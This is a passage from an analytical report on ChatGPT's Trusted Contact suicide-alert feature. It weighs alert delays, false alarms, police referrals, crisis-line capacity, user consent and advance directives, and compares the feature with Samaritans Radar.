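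These steps resemble QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a kind of CPR for suicidal crises. Members of the public learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. But they learn these steps in advance, whereas a contact may first open OpenAI's guide minutes before a call they dread. Saltz and Leibowicz do not report how well QPR works. In the second YST trial, even trained adults produced no lasting drop in suicidal thoughts.

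A psychologist would also learn more from the same conversation. Whiteside told NPR that she would ask a suicidal client what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before, because the answers reveal what triggers the thoughts. A friend can ask the same questions but may not know how to use the answers.

On the other hand, a friend can drive over, stay the night and call again next week. Whiteside said being with other people makes her less likely to attempt suicide. Some contacts will also be quite capable of helping. Sophie Rottenberg's father, for example, is a psychologist who studies depression, and her family had already found her a therapist and doctors.

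OpenAI suggests that the contact could open by saying the user hasn't seemed like themselves lately. This suits an alert badly because it implies that the contact noticed the change unprompted. A user who has seen ChatGPT's notice will probably guess why the contact is calling and may resent the pretence. It seems better for the contact to mention the alert.

### The strain on the contact

OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. That is a fair limit, but it may be little comfort to someone whose friend is not answering the phone at two in the morning. A contact who sees an alert too late may feel guilty for years despite this assurance. In their published comments, the specialists concentrate on the user and say little about how the role could affect the contact.

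Some contacts will be vulnerable themselves. Members of a peer support group, for example, might well name each other, because they trust each other and have been through similar crises. An alert about one member could then reach another who was recently suicidal. OpenAI's eligibility rules for contacts cover only age, so invitees must decide for themselves whether they can cope with the role.

The contact may also have to handle the situation alone. OpenAI's help pages describe no way to reply to an alert, report that the user is safe, or ask the company to alert someone else. If the contact tells another friend, they reveal something the user may have wanted only one person to know. A contact worn down by repeated alerts can withdraw from the role, but the user may take that as a rejection.

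Crisis lines could relieve some of this pressure. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that people can contact these lines about someone else, but the sample alert mentions them only in case the contact is worried about immediate safety. OpenAI could add a sentence saying that a helpline can also advise on how to start the conversation. That would give every contact access to a trained person, at least where such a line exists.

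### An hour's review and the speed of a crisis

OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour but does not say how often it meets that target. Any delay by the contact adds to the wait. If the review takes 40 minutes and the contact checks their phone half an hour later, the user gets a call after about 70 minutes. If the alert arrives at one in the morning and the contact wakes at seven, the total delay is more than six hours.

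Crisis services work to much shorter time limits. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office report on the 988 crisis line, the line generally reroutes an unanswered call to a backup centre after two minutes, and an unanswered text or chat after five.

Some people act on suicidal thoughts very quickly. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of the 15 suicide attempt survivors interviewed described the decision as sudden. One thought that an hour or less passed between deciding and setting out to act. *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention* also found that a short interval between decision and attempt was common. If someone starts typing only after they have decided, an alert could easily come too late.

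Both studies rely on people's memories of a time of extreme distress, and the first is very small. Researchers can interview only survivors, whose attempts may have differed from those of people who died. A sudden decision may also follow a long period of suicidal thoughts. Many participants in the second study had been preoccupied with such thoughts beforehand, and several of the Iranian patients still had mixed feelings when they decided.

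Alerts are most likely to help in that earlier period. The software looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern, and a user may write such things days before any decision. An hour's review matters far more for someone who intends to act that evening than for someone who has felt suicidal all week. OpenAI has not published how many alerts involve each group or how long it usually takes to send one.

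The quickest part of the process is ChatGPT's notice to the user, which comes before the review and encourages them to reach out to their trusted contact themselves. A user who does so could be talking to a friend within a minute, but many people in crisis find it hard to make that call.

A late call can still be useful. If most suicidal crises are brief, as Whiteside's coalition argues, many users will be past the worst by morning, and the contact can help them book an appointment or prepare for the next crisis.

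### If the contact calls the police

OpenAI advises contacts to call the emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger, cannot stay safe or "has a plan to harm themselves". Read literally, the last condition covers any plan, even one with no date. Many correctly flagged users will presumably have some sort of plan, so contacts who follow the advice exactly could call the emergency services about people whom a clinician would help in other ways.

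In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and early in 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did. Trusted Contact leaves the decision about whether to call the police to a friend, who knows less about the conversation than the reviewer who approved the alert. The alert doesn't include where the person is or what they have said, both of which an emergency operator will want to know.

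In many places, police officers respond to such calls. Saltz and Leibowicz consulted clinicians, technology companies and people who had been suicidal, and heard that sending emergency services to someone in crisis can be risky. The danger is greatest for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. The mental health system may also harm people if it treats them as high-risk after their acute distress has passed.

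These accounts do not show how often a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay does harm, or how often it saves a life. When someone is about to attempt suicide, calling emergency services may be the only way to help in time. But the accounts do give contacts a reason to try to speak to the user first, because someone taken to hospital unwillingly may hide their next crisis from everyone.

False alarms increase the danger. In the middle setting of the earlier hypothetical example, a million enrolled users lead to 2,214 alerts a week, 999 of them mistaken. If contacts called the emergency services after one alert in ten, they would make about 221 calls a week, 100 of them about people who were not at serious risk. Most contacts would probably learn that nothing was wrong by talking to the user first, but a contact who gets no answer can't tell whether the user is in danger or asleep with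 their phone on silent.

A contact in the United States could call 988 before involving the police. Its local centres can connect people with nearby mental health services or with mobile crisis teams, which visit the person. This works less well when the contact lives far from the person at risk. GAO explains that 988 generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location and texts by the phone number's area code. A woman in Ohio who calls about a friend in Oregon will normally reach a counsellor in Ohio, who may not know what help is available in Oregon.

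Users could make this decision easier by giving the contact their address and their therapist's number in advance, and by saying when they would want the emergency services involved. OpenAI already recommends talking to the contact before inviting them, which would be a good time to share these details.

### Wilcox's proposal

Wilcox's complaint that the feature puts responsibility back on the user is largely fair. The user has to find the setting, choose someone suitable and keep that person enrolled. OpenAI is responsible for detecting danger and reviewing flags, but it leaves the contact to deal with the crisis.

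Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die by suicide needs a person "trained in suicide risk assessment" who can get them into care. She suggested that this person could join the conversation, ask what was going on and offer to help. Chatterjee said on air that a 988 counsellor would do this right away when a user starts talking about suicide or self-harm.

Connecting the user to a trained counsellor would avoid several weaknesses of the alerts. The user would not need to have named anyone, and nobody would have to wait for a friend to wake up. The counsellor could ask the user about things a reviewer can only guess. A mistaken flag would also do less damage, because the user could explain to the counsellor that they were writing a novel, for example, and no friend would hear about it.

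Some evidence supports introducing people to help directly. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research which found that "warm handoffs", in which one provider personally connects a patient with the next, worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A counsellor joining a chat would be similar to a warm handoff, while a link to a helpline is more like an electronic referral. The comparison is loose, though, because the research was about young patients and health services rather than adults using a chatbot.

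### Whether 988 could cope

988 is already busy. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the line, reports that its network of over 200 local centres has handled more than 25 million contacts since the line launched in July 2022. GAO counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats up to September 2025, an average of roughly 113,000 a week. Over that period, calls rose by about 87% and texts by about 260%.

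The table estimates how much work Wilcox's proposal could add if a tenth of ChatGPT's 900 million users live in the United States and the software and reviewers perform as they do in the middle setting of the earlier example. These assumptions are for illustration only.

| When a counsellor joins | Conversations a week | Compared with 988's weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the software flags a conversation | 1,020,000 | 9 times as many |
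| Only after OpenAI's reviewers confirm the concern | 199,000 | 1.8 times as many |
| After confirmation, if one user in ten accepts | 20,000 | 18% as many |

On these assumptions, 988 could not send a counsellor into every flagged conversation, and most of those conversations would not involve anyone at risk. Waiting for OpenAI's reviewers to confirm each case would cut the number of conversations needing a counsellor by four-fifths, but it would restore the delay of up to an hour. OpenAI would also have to review about 6,000 American conversations an hour, because the proposal would also cover people without a trusted contact. Offering a counsellor in confirmed cases, and letting the user decide, looks much more manageable.

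ChatGPT already refers people to 988, and some of them presumably get in touch, so some of this work would not be new. But the proposal would rely on written conversations, where the line's performance has been least steady. GAO found that the share of calls answered rose between 2022 and 2025, while the shares of texts and chats answered fluctuated. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reported that response times for texts and chats also varied widely in fiscal year 2025. SAMHSA wanted local centres to be answering more than 90% of their texts and chats by September 2026.

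More money would help. The federal government awarded $635.7 million over five years to the non-profit that runs the 988 network, in addition to grants to the states. In *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), Google executives announced in April that the company would give $30 million over three years to helplines around the world. If AI companies want counsellors to take on large numbers of their users, they will have to contribute far more than Google has promised.

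### Whether users would accept a counsellor

The best recent evidence on what users want comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for emotional support. When participants ranked what they wanted from a chatbot, 21.8% put immediate human connection first and 24.8% put it last. Those with more serious conditions were less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

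That last result is a problem for Wilcox's proposal, since the people who most need a counsellor may be the most likely to refuse one. It is equally a problem for Trusted Contact. But a counsellor might be easier to accept than a friend. Participants' most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others, and they may worry less about burdening a stranger whose job is to listen.

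The survey measured what people say they prefer, which may differ from what they would do in a crisis or what would help them. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, so they may have had less need for another person to talk to than users who have told nobody.

In an Australian survey, by contrast, both the general public and people who had used Lifeline, a major crisis service, overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system, according to an article from the Social Science Research Council. But people who contact Lifeline have already chosen human help, so their preference may not hold for ChatGPT users, who have chosen to type to a machine.

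A counsellor who joined a seemingly private conversation unannounced could frighten the user into closing the app. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, argues in Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that people will not share what they are going through unless they know whether a person or a chatbot is answering. ChatGPT could ask the user before bringing in a counsellor and clearly label the counsellor's messages.

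The user would also need to decide what the counsellor can read. Letting the counsellor see everything would save the user from telling the whole story again, but the user would lose the anonymity that helplines normally offer. OpenAI could let the user approve a short summary to pass on.

### Countries without a comparable line

988 serves only the United States and its territories, while Trusted Contact is available in most of the world. Even within the United States, 988 offers less support in Spanish than in English. Its backup centres work only in English, so someone waiting for a Spanish-speaking counsellor has no backup, and there is no limit on how long they might wait.

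Helplines exist in many other countries. ThroughLine connects online platforms with crisis services, and its *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises verified helplines in 178 countries. That figure does not show how many counsellors each line has or whether it could take over a conversation from ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to reach agreements with many organizations, each with its own rules on confidentiality and calling the emergency services.

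A named friend has some advantages over a helpline. The friend speaks the user's language, and ChatGPT can alert them without an agreement with a national service. Where helplines are scarce or overstretched, Trusted Contact may be the only way for ChatGPT to involve another person in the crisis.

### Whether crisis lines work

Wilcox's proposal also assumes that talking to a counsellor helps. On its helpline page, OpenAI says research shows that these conversations significantly reduce distress and can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* makes a similar claim about distress. Neither page cites a study, and both companies prepared their pages with ThroughLine, which earns its income by referring people to helplines.

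Feeling calmer at the end of a call also does not mean that a caller will survive the following months. The effect on suicide attempts is hard to measure because people who contact a helpline differ from those who do not, and researchers cannot ethically refuse help to half of the callers for comparison.

The trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed offer some indirect support for using trained counsellors. Brief help, mostly from clinicians or other trained workers, was linked to fewer repeat suicide attempts. The participants were already in contact with health services, so the result may not apply to a single conversation with a stranger. Still, such help is closer to what a 988 counsellor does than to what a friend does after an alert.

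### What AI companies have built so far

AI companies have made helplines easier to reach, but the services described here don't bring a counsellor into the chat. Reuters (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all hired ThroughLine in recent years. ChatGPT now lets users contact local helplines with one click. OpenAI's page about these helplines also recommends coping skills from Now Matters Now, Whiteside's organization.

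In April, Google announced a "one-touch" panel for its chatbot Gemini. When Gemini detects a possible suicidal crisis, the user can chat with, call or text a hotline from the panel, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows a banner with helplines and a link to a safety plan made by the non-profit Koko. The plan takes about five minutes to complete, and a user can fill it in while waiting for a counsellor. If someone dismisses the banner, it does not return for about two hours.

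All of these tools require the user to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not pass conversations to helplines, which protects privacy but means the counsellor starts with no information. In October, Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* on new research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources.

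In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, ideally before a crisis became acute. It warned that this would take time, and it did not mention the network when it launched Trusted Contact just over eight months later.

### Alerts in addition to helplines

In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes Trusted Contact as "another layer of support" alongside helplines, not a replacement for them.

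This is a good reply to anyone who fears the alerts will replace 988, but it does not answer Wilcox, who thinks referrals were inadequate to begin with. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it. If someone ignores the helpline, an alert can at least lead a contact to check on them, provided they named one earlier.

The two approaches could also work together. While OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged conversation, ChatGPT could offer the user a live counsellor. Users who accept would get trained help during the hour when Trusted Contact currently provides none, and their contact could follow up the next day. If a user refuses, the alert would still go to their contact.

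## User autonomy, privacy and the choice to be watched over

An alert can go to the contact even if the user does not want it sent at that moment. In the launch announcement, Evans praised Trusted Contact for preserving users' "choice and autonomy". Whether it does depends on which decisions users make themselves.

### Three kinds of consent

A user might consent to having a trusted contact, to OpenAI's staff reading a flagged conversation, or to a particular alert being sent. The user fully controls only whether to have a contact.

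| Decision | What the user controls | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Having a contact | Whether to have one, whom to invite and when to remove them | The age limit and the limit of one contact |
| Human review of a flagged conversation | Nothing beyond ticking the consent box at set-up | What the software flags and who reads it |
| A particular alert | No documented way to cancel it | Whether to send it |

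The contact also has to agree. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, a user cannot send a second invitation to someone who has actively declined the first. A contact who accepts but later wants to leave has to write to OpenAI's support team, and the removal can take up to a week, so an alert might still reach them after they have asked to leave.

The second kind of consent is weaker. OpenAI mentions a consent checkbox in its set-up instructions but does not give its wording. ChatGPT warns the user before any human review but offers no opportunity to refuse. OpenAI describes this warning as being about the contact, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT also tells the user that a stranger at the company may read the conversation.

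OpenAI staff may review a user's conversations even if the user has no trusted contact. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI explains that trained personnel assess accounts and conversations that its systems flag for possible rule violations, such as planning violence.

OpenAI's help pages describe no button or reply that stops an individual alert. A user who sees the notice could type an explanation, for example that they were quoting a song, but OpenAI does not say whether the reviewer would see it. The user could also remove the contact before the review ends, but may have less than an hour to do so. The help pages do not rule out alerting a contact whom the user has just removed, though that would be odd.

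OpenAI has good reason not to offer a cancel button, because someone who intended to die could press it. But it could let users object and show the objection to the reviewer, who would still decide whether to send the alert. Wrongly flagged users could then explain the mistake, and the reviewer would have more information.

### Choosing in advance

Evans and the members of Whiteside's focus groups all favour choosing a contact in advance. This preference rests on the idea that people can judge what they will need in a crisis better when they are calm than during the crisis. If so, acting on the earlier choice respects their autonomy even if they object at the time.

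The psychiatric advance directive is a legal document based on the same idea. A person with a mental illness writes it while well to set out what others should do in a later crisis. SAMHSA's *A Practical Guide to Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2019) describes two parts, which people can use together or separately. In one, the person gives instructions about matters such as medication, hospital admission, childcare or contacting an employer. In the other, they appoint someone they trust to make decisions for them. The directive takes effect when a doctor or psychologist finds that the person cannot make treatment decisions, and it stops applying once they can again.

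Many more people want a psychiatric advance directive than have one. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons* (Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 1,011 people who used community mental health services in five US cities. Between 66% and 77% said they would want a directive if somebody helped them complete it, but only 4% to 13% had one. According to SAMHSA, 85% reported at least one barrier when asked why they didn't have one. Some did not understand directives well enough, and others had nobody they trusted to make decisions for them. Having nobody they trust would also keep people from naming a Trusted Contact in ChatGPT.

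In a trial with 469 people, about 61% of those offered a session with a trained facilitator completed a directive, compared with 3% of those who received a brochure, written information and a referral. OpenAI's help pages are more like the brochure than the facilitated session. Naming a contact is much easier than writing a legal document, so the 3% figure doesn't predict how many people will sign up for Trusted Contact, but the trial shows that people who don't sign up haven't necessarily decided against it.

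Directives may also help. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports a trial with 394 participants, half of whom were offered help from peer workers. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of that group had a compulsory hospital admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. In the peer-worker group, 107 people completed a directive, but only 29 of them used it in a crisis during that time, so some of the benefit may have come from talking with the peer workers. If so, OpenAI's optional advice to talk to the contact before inviting them may matter more than it seems.

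A directive also gives people more say than Trusted Contact does. Srebnik and Kim (2006), in *Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives*, found that 62 of the 106 participants in their own research chose a personal trigger for their directive, most often the use of crisis services or a hospital admission. People can also use a directive to list anyone who should not visit them in hospital. ChatGPT users can choose who receives an alert but not what triggers it, so they cannot, for instance, ask for an alert only if they mention a suicide plan.

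### When the person changes their mind

A directive would be of little use if its author could cancel it during the crisis it was written for. SAMHSA explains that once a clinician has found someone incapable of deciding, that person cannot revoke the directive until they recover the ability. But Mental Health America, a non-profit, notes that in some places people can reserve the right, in writing, to cancel even during a crisis. Srebnik and Kim report that many patients prefer directives they can revoke.

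Other people want to be held to their earlier decision, and can use a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, which tells clinicians to overrule a later refusal of treatment. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% of whom thought such directives were a good idea. Of the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82% were in favour, most of them because illness distorts their thinking. Another 12% were against, some of whom said their thinking remains valid when they are unwell.

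Only 5.6% of the people on the charity mailing list completed the survey, so respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 but that very few people still complete them.

Trusted Contact binds its users much less than an advance directive does, because they can remove the contact at any time. An alert is also far milder than compulsory treatment, so its safeguards don't need to be as strong. But the argument for advance choice still has a gap, because a standard directive overrides a person's current wishes only after a clinician has judged that they cannot decide for themselves, and nobody makes that judgment before an alert.

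SAMHSA's examples of incapacity include psychosis, mania, delirium and unconsciousness, but many people with suicidal thoughts are in none of these states. A user who types "please don't tell my brother" may be capable of making that decision, and it is not obvious why having opted in six months earlier should outweigh it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points to a similar difficulty, since clinicians would usually enforce such contracts while the patient was probably still legally competent.

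Srebnik and Kim also discuss the scholar Dresser's objection that people cannot know what they will want in circumstances they cannot foresee. They reply that people who write psychiatric directives generally have plenty of experience to draw on. That is a good answer for the members of Whiteside's groups, who know what a crisis is like and perhaps which friend coped well with the last one, but a user who has never been suicidal can only guess what they would want.

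### Abuse, pressure and removal in a crisis

A woman might name her husband as her contact before he becomes abusive. An alert would then tell him that she may be suicidal, which he could use to frighten her or to argue that she is unfit to look after their children. She can remove him in the settings, but OpenAI then sends him a brief notice of the removal, and he may demand an explanation. OpenAI's guidance gives her a slight excuse by telling removed contacts that they may have been ineligible because of their age, but few husbands will believe it.

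Removing him silently would be safer for her. But if OpenAI removed every contact silently, other former contacts would still expect to hear from it if something went wrong. OpenAI could keep notifying removed contacts by default and let users turn the notice off if they fear the contact's reaction.

A controlling partner could also press someone into enrolling and naming him as the contact. SAMHSA says that witnesses to an advance directive attest that the person is making it voluntarily, but these witnesses are typically friends or relatives, who may be the ones applying the pressure. The only safeguard in Trusted Contact is the checkbox, which a partner with access to the user's phone could tick before accepting the invitation on his own phone.

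He would learn little from it, since the contact never sees a conversation and is alerted only if suicide comes up. The user may be harmed more by losing a place where she could talk about suicidal thoughts without his finding out. OpenAI could reduce the risk by periodically asking users, in a message that does not name the contact, whether they still want their current settings.

The opposite problem arises when a user in despair removes a contact they chose carefully while well. OpenAI describes no waiting period, so the removal presumably takes effect at once. The rules on revoking a directive exist largely to prevent this kind of reversal. The contact receives the removal notice, and a close friend may guess that something is wrong and call. But the notice doesn't warn of danger, and the friend could just as easily take it as a snub.

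A 24-hour delay would protect this user but endanger the woman with the abusive husband. People could choose at set-up whether a later removal takes effect immediately or after a day, much as some patients can choose whether their directive is revocable. Immediate removal should remain the default, because a delay could expose someone to violence and would not stop a user determined to avoid an alert, who could stop typing in that account. Even the optional delay would need an exception for people who report abuse, because a controlling partner could select it for them.

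### Whether people will stop confiding

NDTV asked whether people would stop confiding in ChatGPT if it might report them. Some evidence suggests that people hide suicidal thoughts from professionals for reasons that include fear of being held in hospital, which Saltz and Leibowicz heard about, and shame, which Sophie Rottenberg felt.

Bad experiences of treatment can give people concrete reasons to fear coercion. SAMHSA cites a study in which 82% of respondents had been through a crisis involving coercive care that they found very disturbing. Their experiences included police transport, handcuffs, physical restraint and forced medication. SAMHSA's guide presents such experiences as a reason to write directives, but they are also an obvious reason not to tell anyone about the next crisis.

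This evidence is about health services and the police, which can detain people. It does not show how alerts affect what people tell a chatbot. The closest evidence on chatbots is the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. People with more serious conditions were less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone confided less as a result.

An alert to a friend should frighten users less than a doctor who can detain them, although the friend may call the police. Their fear depends largely on what they believe will happen. Someone who has seen a headline about ChatGPT and the police may assume that any mention of suicide leads to a report, even if they have never named a contact.

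Because the feature is opt-in, the alerts can only reduce the privacy of people who enrolled. A user who learns from a first notice that a remark nearly led ChatGPT to alert their sister may phrase things more carefully from then on, which would make a later crisis harder to detect. OpenAI could check for this by comparing how often enrolled users mention suicide before and after their first notice, and by counting how many remove their contact soon afterwards.

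It is less clear how much harm such silence would do. Users who stopped telling ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts might confide in someone close to them instead, as Reiley believes her daughter would have done without the chatbot. In that case, the alerts would have achieved their purpose indirectly. But if these users told nobody, they would lose even ChatGPT's encouragement to call a helpline.

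### Samaritans Radar

An earlier alert system shows how people can react to being monitored without their consent. On 29 October 2014, Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter plug-in that let subscribers monitor other people's accounts. It searched tweets for words and phrases that suggested somebody was struggling to cope, then emailed the subscriber the tweet and guidance on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's worrying post.

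Samaritans Radar did not notify the people whose tweets it scanned or give them a chance to refuse. According to HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar*, the privacy policy promised that these people would never know. Critics, including Twitter users from the mental health community, objected to the loss of privacy and feared that people would censor their own tweets. They also pointed out that bullies could sign up as easily as friends.

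Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologized a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reported that chief executive Catherine Johnstone attributed the decision to concerns about data protection and privacy. The charity deleted all the data. Samaritans' own account describes a fear of self-censorship but gives no measurements, so Radar is evidence of people's objections but not of changes in their behaviour.

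Trusted Contact avoids the features of Radar that caused most of the anger. The user picks the recipient and sees a notice before any alert, and the alert does not pass on the user's words. Ant Meads, a young man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, was one of Radar's few defenders with experience of mental illness. He sometimes used Twitter to call for help and welcomed the idea of software that would alert his friends. HuffPost UK's writer argued that a tool under Meads's own control would have had a very different reception. Trusted Contact is fairly close to such a tool.

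In one respect, though, OpenAI asks for more trust than Samaritans did. Radar scanned tweets that subscribers could already read, while OpenAI's software examines conversations that nobody else was meant to see. Vague consent is therefore a more serious fault in Trusted Contact than in a tool that scans public posts.

### Whether OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and this policy probably still holds for adults. In April 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it described only support within ChatGPT, such as crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directions to seek emergency help. It did not repeat the 2025 statement but does not appear to have reversed it.

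Minors are an exception. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, a repost of a news report, OpenAI said it would try to reach the parents of a user under 18 who showed signs of distress, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear what happens with adults or whether any of these cases involved a danger only to the user.

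The main Trusted Contact help page does not make clear whether OpenAI ever calls the police about an adult's suicide risk. OpenAI says there that it may share "information related to trusted contacts" with authorities where the law requires it or where this is necessary to protect safety. The sentence appears in a passage about contacts' personal data and may have nothing to do with suicidal users, but a nervous reader could easily take it as a warning. A plain sentence explaining OpenAI's practice would help people decide whether to enrol.

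### Opt-in or on by default

The argument for turning alerts on by default is that an opt-in feature misses some people who need help. Shame and the feeling of being a burden can keep someone from naming a contact, and it seems harsh to treat that as a free decision to go without help. Therapists, too, may break confidentiality without consent when a patient's life is in immediate danger.

OpenAI already automatically alerts the parents of teenagers with linked accounts, but parents are legally responsible for their children, and most adults have nobody in that role. Automatic alerts may also be unreliable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that the alerts had not worked.

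The main objection to default alerts for adults is that OpenAI would have to decide whom to tell. A wrong choice could alert the person the user is hiding from. Mistaken alerts would also reach the friends and families of users who never agreed to alerts. If any user's conversations could lead to an alert, all users would have a reason to hold back, including those who now confide in ChatGPT because they have told nobody else.

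The comparison with therapists is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's reviewers have only the conversation to judge from, while a therapist has usually met the patient, can ask questions before breaking confidentiality and answers to a professional body for the decision.

Opt-in is the better rule for alerts to friends and relatives, but that does not justify leaving the feature in a settings menu that many users never open, because people cannot choose something they have never heard of. Wilcox's proposal to offer everyone the option of a trusted contact before an emergency would leave the choice to users and reach some of the people who seem to need default alerts. The trials of advance directives suggest that active help can greatly increase voluntary sign-up, although a prompt in an app will do less than a session with a trained person.

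An offer to chat with a crisis counsellor, which the user could decline in private, would be a better candidate for a default feature.
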